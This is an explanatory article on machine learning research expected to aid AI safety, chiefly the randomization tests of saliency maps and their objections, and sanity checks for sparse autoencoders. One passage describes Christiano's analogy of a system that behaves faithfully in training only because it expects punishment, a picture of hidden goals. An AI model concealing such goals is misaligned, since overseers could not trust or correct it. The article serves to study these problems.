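# Machine learning research that was expected to help AI safety and largely did not

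## Why general machine learning research was expected to help safety

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI safety is the work of keeping such systems from doing serious harm, which for many of its researchers includes harm on the scale of human extinction. Most machine learning research is undirected, meaning that it does not aim to reduce risks from AI. People do it to raise accuracy, cut costs, or understand why the methods work.

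Safety researchers have often predicted that research not aimed at safety would make AI safer anyway. In the four lines of work considered here, most of the expected help did not arrive. The first is saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how much it supposedly mattered to a model's output. The second is generalization bounds, which are theorems that cap the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The third is the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool that describes how extremely wide networks train. The fourth is a family of methods for keeping a model reliable, or at least suitably unsure, on inputs unlike its training data.

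### Training and testing

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. Suppose the input is a chest X-ray and the output is a probability of pneumonia. Training starts from random weights and a dataset of X-rays with labels that doctors supplied. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels, so a lower loss means a better fit. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves all the weights a small step the other way and repeats this many thousands of times:

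$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can see the data, the network and the update rule, and can record every weight and gradient during training. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the interaction between these parts still can't be described simply.

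A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data, since a large network can memorize its examples. Engineers therefore test it on a set of examples held back from training. If a network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 held-back X-rays, its true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. This estimate assumes that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption).

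The assumption often fails. When a hospital buys a new scanner, or the model is used in a country with different patients, the inputs come from a distribution $p^*$ that differs from the training distribution $p_0$. This is called distribution shift. In a mild case, only the mix of inputs changes, and the right answer for any given X-ray stays the same. Engineers cannot confirm even this from the unlabelled X-rays that arrive in use, so the test score may stop applying without anyone noticing.

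### What a test score leaves open

Safety researchers need to know at least four things about a model that they cannot learn from a good test score. One is why the model gave a particular output. For example, a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis wants to know what the model based it on. Saliency maps are meant to show this.

Another concern is how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Ideally, it would still perform well on them, or indicate when it could not. But a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings tends to make many mistakes on noisy ones and to assign high confidence to those mistakes.

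Safety also depends on the rate of rare but severe failures. Critch (2020) calculated in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that if AI systems carry out an operation a million times, each one must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994% for people to be just 55% sure that none ends in disaster, because $0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55$. Establishing such a rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about five million independent trials without a disaster, under the same conditions as the real operations. When the stakes are low, a much higher failure rate is acceptable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe for such settings after training in which AI systems argue against each other. The argument relies on an upper limit on the error rate, which continued training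 maintains while the system is in use. A generalization bound is also an upper limit on an error rate, so it at least has the right form for such an argument.

Safety researchers also need to know which rule a model has learned when several rules fit the training data. Suppose all the pneumonia X-rays in a dataset come from one hospital, which puts a metal tag in its images, and all the healthy X-rays come from hospitals that don't. A model could then score perfectly by looking for either cloudy lungs or the tag, and a test set from the same hospitals wouldn't show which rule it had learned. The link between the tag and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but not in general. A theory that predicted which rule a model would learn could reveal the problem before anyone used the model. The neural tangent kernel is one attempt at such a theory.

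### Christiano's worst-case techniques

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), published a post about rare, severe failures. He argued that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough if one failure can do irreversible damage. He considered such failures one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might prove impossible. He suggested adversarial training, verification and interpretability as remedies. All three were active research areas in mainstream machine learning, and Christiano described himself as an outsider to them.

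In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and engineers then train the model on them. The hope is that no failures remain once the search finds none, but Christiano did not think this was safe to assume. If finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, the 25th takes about a year and the 30th about 34 years. The world is vastly larger than any training run, so the model will keep failing in new ways after the adversary has stopped searching.

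Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. This takes a lot of computation for large networks. It also requires a precise definition of bad behaviour, and Christiano thought this seemed more likely to make verification unworkable than the computation did. He suggested using a trusted model of a human overseer as the definition. The model could be slow because it would need to run only during verification, not every time the system acted. One commenter objected that a guarantee would take far more queries to that overseer than training does. The reply was that this might not hold if the property was easy for a network to satisfy.

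His case for interpretability, which he called transparency, was more unusual. He argued that training shapes only the parts of a network that do something on the training data. A failure that draws on the model's intelligence must therefore use machinery that was already active during training, though under different conditions. Researchers could look for that machinery during training instead of searching all possible inputs for failures. He compared this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans might behave like faithful mathematicians for generations, while a look inside their heads might reveal that they work only because they expect to die otherwise. One of his two examples of transparency research was *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the 2013 paper that introduced gradient-based saliency maps.

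Christiano called all of these approaches very difficult and assumed help from an overseer considerably smarter than the model. He also warned that if developers kept selecting against the failures they could see, only undetected failures might remain. Earlier versions of his list had included Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible weights instead of a single setting, so that disagreement among them can signal uncertainty. By 2018 he had grown pessimistic enough about them to drop them.

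### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch's post of November 2020 is the closest thing to a numerical forecast. It grew out of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a report by Critch and David Krueger that relates twenty-nine research directions to existential risk, according to the 2020 announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, scored ten existing fields for their helpfulness to "existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI risks comparable to human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. He did not assume that only safety-minded people would use the fields' results, so the scores are a fair record of what one researcher expected from the fields' ordinary work.

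In the table, educational value is what a safety-minded researcher would gain from learning the field. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary, so a low number means progress is nearly adequate.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
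| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and their decisions) | 3/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents together) | 2/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
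| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

Critch scored interpretability high because he expected it to stop developers from misjudging their own systems and to make developers easier to hold to account. He thought its most important use might be in diplomacy, since institutions and nations that can inspect each other's AI systems can more easily make agreements about them. He singled out Cynthia Rudin's work on models whose reasoning people can follow without a separate explanation produced afterwards, and his reading list included her paper against explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions. Saliency maps are explanations produced afterwards, so their failures count only partly against his score of 8/10.

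Critch gave 1/10 to out-of-distribution robustness, the study of how models cope with data that differs from their training data. He argued that companies need robust products and will pay for them, so progress would mostly speed up the release of AI systems. This objection applies even if the methods work. He added that researchers in the field rarely think about society and therefore overlook the effects of what they help build.

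Christiano disagreed in the comments. Critch's model assumed that a company releases a system once its reliability $r$ reaches a fixed level $X$, so better research brings the release forward but leaves the released system's reliability at $X$. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities and release a system when, say, its reliability plus its speed, $r + s$, reaches a threshold. Under that model, research that raises reliability makes released systems more reliable, though also slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor, but neither he nor Christiano offered data.

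Christiano also argued that the basic problem robustness research addresses is that developers can test for a property only at training time but need it to hold ever after. Critch had himself raised a version of this problem, asking how anyone can know that an operation that was safe the first thousand times will be safe a million times as the setting changes. He thought this made the field worth learning from. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, saw a more practical role for robustness research. If a government demands that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human, developers must first train for that property and then make sure it holds in situations the training did not cover.

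Everyone in the exchange assumed that robustness research would succeed. Critch's forecast for 2030 scored its neglect at 1/10, which amounts to predicting that technical progress would be nearly adequate within ten years. If the methods do not work, the low helpfulness score may still turn out to be right, but not for the reason Critch gave.

### Hopes for general progress and for theory

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the safety community often assumed adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, would come naturally as systems grew more capable. It cites evidence against this assumption, including that game-playing systems of the AlphaZero type, though superhuman at their games, had turned out to be highly vulnerable to such inputs. Dan Hendrycks and a co-author had made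 a similar case in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022). They argued that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily bring robustness, and that no model at the time matched human robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits.

Hopes for theory have lasted longer. In 2026 Simon and colleagues still listed rigorous foundations for safety work among the goals of a theory of deep learning, arguing that society will struggle to regulate a technology it cannot clearly describe. They concede that theory plays little role in daily practice. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the field has relatively few predictive theories that extrapolate reliably far beyond the conditions in which researchers tested them. This is a serious gap for safety, because predictions would be most useful in unfamiliar conditions.

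### What counts as help

A line of research helped safety if safety work came to rely on its method or its result, or if it correctly predicted a safety-relevant behaviour of AI systems. Safety work relies on a method when the people who test, monitor or train systems for safety would have to change what they do if the method proved wrong. Citations and general influence on how researchers think are not enough, since nearly every famous line of research has plenty of both. Engineering success is not enough either. For example, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* credits theory with predicting how the best learning rate changes as models grow. Such a prediction can save a developer a good deal of trial and error, but it does not show whether the finished model is safe.

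A line of research with mixed motives counts as undirected if its founding papers gave scientific or engineering reasons for the work and most of it would have happened without concern about risks from AI. A few later papers motivated by safety do not change the classification.

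## Saliency maps and the tests that scrambled the model

Saliency maps usually score individual pixels of an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produce almost the same convincing-looking map after the network's learned weights have been replaced with random numbers.

### How the methods compute a map

Most methods start from the score $S(x)$ that a network computes for one class, such as pneumonia, before it converts its scores into probabilities. The plain gradient map, which comes from the 2013 paper that Christiano cited, gives the rate at which this score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

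$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Training uses a gradient too, but there the weights vary. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy. Gradient times input, $x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the result usually looks more like the object in the picture.

Both methods can go wrong where the score has levelled off. Suppose a pneumonia score rises in step with cloudiness $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. For a lung with $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, although cloudiness is the only reason for the score. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, to the real one:

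$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(p(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$$

Here $i$ numbers the pixels, and $p(t)$ is the point that lies a fraction $t$ of the way along the path.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the lung example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by $x - \bar{x} = 2$ gives 1, which is the whole score. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

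Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. To compute a gradient, software works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and blocks the signal at every ReLU that was switched off for this input. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. If $f^l$ is the unit's output and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal it passes down is

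$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\; \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\; R^{l+1}$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are much sharper, but they are no longer gradients of the score.

Grad-CAM works near the output end of a convolutional network, which is a network that slides small filters across an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid's $Z$ cells to get a weight for that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

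$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a blurry patch, which Guided Grad-CAM multiplies by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the same image.

### A linear model worked by hand

The methods can disagree even about a model simple enough to understand completely. One example is $S(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 - x_3$, which gives the input $(0, 4, 1)$ a score of 1. The last two rows of the table show the maps after random numbers have replaced the weights.

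| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient (the weights) | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, random weights | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input, random weights | 0 | −4 | 1.5 |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ highest because a small change in $x_1$ would move the score most. Gradient times input assigns $x_1$ a value of 0 because $x_1$ is 0 in this example and added nothing to the score. Neither map is wrong, but they give opposite answers about whether $x_1$ "mattered".

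The choice of baseline can change which input looks most important in an integrated gradients map. With a baseline of all zeros, the map here is the same as gradient times input. With a baseline of $(1, 1, 1)$, it is $(-2, 1.5, 0)$, so $x_1$ goes from no importance to the most.

In the bottom row, gradient times input ranks the features by absolute value as $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$ both before and after the weights change, because the 4 in the input outweighs any modest change in the weights. With signs included, changing the weights reverses the order. A picture that shows only the size of each score would therefore look much the same for two unrelated models.

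### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Saliency maps are hard to check directly because nobody knows which pixels a large network really used. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested a weaker requirement, that a map explaining a network should change when the network's weights do, since the weights store what it has learned. In cascading randomization, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

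One of their models was Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST's pictures of clothing. They compared maps with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the pixel scores, with their signs
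- the same correlation on absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images
- a correlation based on the direction of edges

To check that high values meant something, they compared real maps with random noise. The average similarity was below 0.005 on every measure.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. When the team completely randomized a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps from before and after were virtually indistinguishable. Grad-CAM did not pass on every measure, however, since its SSIM values on ImageNet stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed.

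Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results, for the reason illustrated in the bottom row of the table. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In the other test, the team scrambled the training labels instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled examples right. Such a network has memorized its examples and does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels cannot explain the relationship between images and labels, because the shuffled network never learned it. The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed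 substantially. Those from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed but the digit stayed clearly visible, so an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a legitimate explanation.

### Edge detectors and reconstructed inputs

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that it looked strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They warned of confirmation bias. Anyone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted, and knows that the network classified the image as a bird, will tend to read the outline as the reason.

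They also showed how a saliency method can act as an edge detector on a very simple network. The network slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at any pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area such as clear sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

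*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) had already analyzed guided backpropagation in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights. It proved that with enough filters, the resulting map is approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen. For a single small patch of the image, the argument is that random filters point in all directions, and the ReLUs switch off those that point away from the patch. The rest point partly towards it, so when they are averaged, their sideways components cancel and the result points in the direction of the patch.

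A plain gradient multiplies each of these filters by a random positive or negative number from the layer above, and the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative numbers, so the filters add up instead of cancelling, and the patch reappears. For 3×3×3 filters, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

The theorem covers only random networks, but Nie and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained one. The guided backpropagation map for a photo of a tabby cat hardly changed when they computed it for other, randomly chosen classes.

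Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause for related methods, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass "relevance" back through the network and count only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Long products of such matrices forget where they started. For example, the columns of

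$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Its square has the columns $(5,4)$ and $(4,5)$, and its cube $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$. The columns soon point in nearly the same direction, and from then on it hardly matters which signal enters at the output end. On the image network VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photo were almost identical.

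Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods with modified backpropagation rules, and only DeepLIFT responded to changes in the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they removed the mixing, it failed too, which is good evidence that they had found the right cause.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) gave a more favourable explanation of the same behaviour in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They showed that guided backpropagation, LRP and two other methods all filter out terms that pull the map away from the input. They also proved that any such filter approximately returns the input in a random network with one hidden layer. Their proof assumes only that the weights favour no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed Gaussian weights. They interpret these maps as showing the input information that a network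 uses, not as scoring the importance of pixels. That would explain why the maps look sensible and survive randomization, but it also makes them less useful to a doctor who wants to know why a network diagnosed pneumonia and not something else.

### Objections to the test

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in 2018 that their method passes the test if one compares signed maps. The signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues published agree with this. The usual way of displaying the map, which drops the signs, fails the test.

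Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the problem to the factor $x - \bar{x}$ in the formula, which does not depend on the model. Without that factor, the SSIM between the maps from before and after randomization was almost half as high. They then tested BERT, a language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Its maps became dissimilar as soon as randomization began, even with the factor included. The numbers that represent a word do not form a picture, and summing them into one score per word lets positive and negative values cancel. These experiments used only about ten inputs each, but the mechanism is simple and believable.

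*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of tasks confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because it determines the label. Their saliency maps would then look alike even if the saliency method were perfect.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that separate these. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also placed pairs of ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one photo determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the randomization test on all of these tasks, producing clearly different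 maps for trained and random networks. In the paired photos, it highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The method still fails on ordinary photographs, where its map stays the same while the model's behaviour changes completely. The result also seems compatible with the finding of Sixt and colleagues that the last layers have no influence, because training on a new task also changes the early layers, and a map can respond to those alone. Yona and Greenfeld compared only two saliency methods and judged the maps by eye, which limits the evidence.

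The most technical criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Most of them had helped to develop LRP, which does badly on the test, but their main point is a matter of arithmetic. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise the covariance is about zero, the factor is tiny, and the test records a large change. A method that ignored the model and printed random dots would get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks behave a lot like noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

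Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing a network from the top preserves some of its original behavior. The lower layers still work, and if they do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into random weights, and one group's activations are five times the other's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 6% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have connections that skip layers and carry the old signal past the random weights. In one ResNet, class scores from before and after a single layer was randomized were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and the test would penalize it for that.

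Guided backpropagation did better on a different kind of test. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photos. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that affected the network's confidence more than those found by plain gradients or integrated gradients. Blurring has its own problems, since it creates images unlike those the network trained on, but the result makes it hard to dismiss guided backpropagation as a mere edge detector. Its map most likely shows which parts of an image the network responds to strongly, and reveals little about why the network chose one class over another.

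In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. One version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise that had raised the scores of gradient methods. Those methods then scored worse, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so this kind of noise explains a small part of the original differences.

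Their other version does not compare maps at all. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of a map, using the entropy of its scores, before and after the whole network is randomized:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network. A random network's outputs are more disordered, so a faithful map should become more disordered too. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none closely tracked the change in the network's output.

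The principle behind the test still holds. Binder and colleagues say they accept it, as do Yona and Greenfeld. If scrambling changes what a model does and the map stays the same, the map cannot explain what changed. A faithful explanation must therefore pass the test, provided that the scrambling altered the model's behaviour on that input. Passing does not show that a map is faithful, since random dots also pass. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the test as pass or fail and not use it to rank the methods that pass.

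### Later use on images

Researchers soon began to expect new methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified form of gradient times input whose maps lose the outline of the object when the weights are random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to networks that draw boxes around objects. A variant of guided backpropagation failed on one of these detectors, so the result can depend on the network as well as the method.

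The warning that passing the test is not sufficient has had less effect. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports that randomizing the classifier's weights changes the maps a great deal. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so it cannot support that conclusion.

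### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

The same idea has since reached a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models. When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild these activations $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

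$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, or "feature", that the model has learned. Some want to use these features to understand a model's safety mechanisms or to spot signs of misalignment. To label a feature, they have a language model read the texts that activate it most strongly and write a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

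In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated Adebayo and colleagues' weight test on this tool. They trained a separate autoencoder on each layer they studied in trained and randomized Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One kind of randomization redrew every weight but kept the average and spread of each original weight matrix. Another kept the trained representations of words and randomized the rest. A third used the model as it was before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model noise in place of words.

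The researchers scored 100 features for each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was clearer in the smallest model, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that the scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

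Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may yield describable features because language itself has structure, such as the rarity of words like "serendipitous", which random layers preserve or even strengthen. Their experiments with small artificial examples gave some support to both possibilities but did not settle which one explains the results in language models. They also compared the features' complexity by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different words and word fragments. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models, where many features responded to just one or a few words. Autoencoders therefore find something in trained models that is missing from random ones, but the standard score does not measure it.

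Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scrambled the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial data with known features: 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce its input well without finding most of the true features.

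They then compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. The scores in their abstract are nearly tied: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a given concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

These figures make the autoencoders look worse than the full results do. The near-ties come mainly from the mildest baseline, in which each direction starts out random and can move during training as long as its cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or above. This limit still allows a lot of learning, because a direction of length 1 at the limit has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, and training can point that component anywhere in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

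When Korznikov and colleagues froze the random directions completely, the share of variation that one type of autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the mild baseline. For another type, the score for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. When they froze the part that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of the features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the average for ordinary autoencoders was 0.90. So three of the four standard measures can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a fully random one. The exception is concept detection, where fully frozen random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

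## Whether saliency maps help people find faults in a model

A saliency map that depends on a network's weights may still be useless to the person looking at it. Saliency maps were supposed to let an engineer or a doctor see that a model relied on the wrong thing and decide not to use the model. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a stronger claim, that in the extreme case a single test image and its explanation are enough to expose the fault.

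### Experiments with planted faults

Testing whether saliency maps help people find faults requires models with known faults, so researchers usually plant them. They add a pattern to the training images of one class, train a network, and confirm that the pattern controls the network's answers. Then they check whether the maps highlight the pattern, or whether people looking at the maps notice it.

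In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of these predictions, first without and then with explanations from LIME. LIME perturbs an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. For a photo, it displays the regions that most supported the prediction.

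Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The effect is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. The classifier's ten predictions included a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky, which may be why almost half the students had already guessed the fault.

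In another of their experiments, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94.0% right on its test set but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on things like message headers and authors' names. A version trained on cleaned posts got 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the web pages. An engineer comparing test scores would have picked the worse classifier, but most online workers who saw a few explained examples from each picked the better one. Each explanation listed up to six words, so it was easy to see when a classifier relied on something irrelevant, such as a person's name.

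Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a stricter test with 1,150 participants. People studied photos with a model's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers to new photos without maps. Someone who had worked out the model's rule should do well. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions.

| Task | No maps | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
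|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, model biased towards backgrounds | 62% | 66% | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Types of leaf | 75% | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| ImageNet photos, half of them misclassified | 60% | 60% | 59% | 56% | 54% |

The maps helped people most when the model simply relied on the background, which a heatmap can show directly. They did not help people understand why a strong model failed on ordinary photos, which is closer to what a safety team would want to know. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual measures of a map's faithfulness did not predict how useful it was to people. The difficulty of telling what the highlighted region contained was a better predictor.

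### Four faults in one study

Julius Adebayo, who had led the randomization tests, next examined which faults the maps could reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), he, Muelly and colleagues sorted faults by whether they come from the training data, the model's weights or the inputs the model receives in use, and deliberately introduced four faults.

| Fault | How they planted it | What happened to the maps |
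|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong training labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of bird and dog photos | They looked much as they did with correct labels (SSIM 0.73–0.99) |
| Damaged weights | Randomized the layers from the top down | Those from guided backpropagation and related methods barely changed |
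| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | They often resembled the right network's maps, though for most methods the pixel rankings were nearly unrelated |

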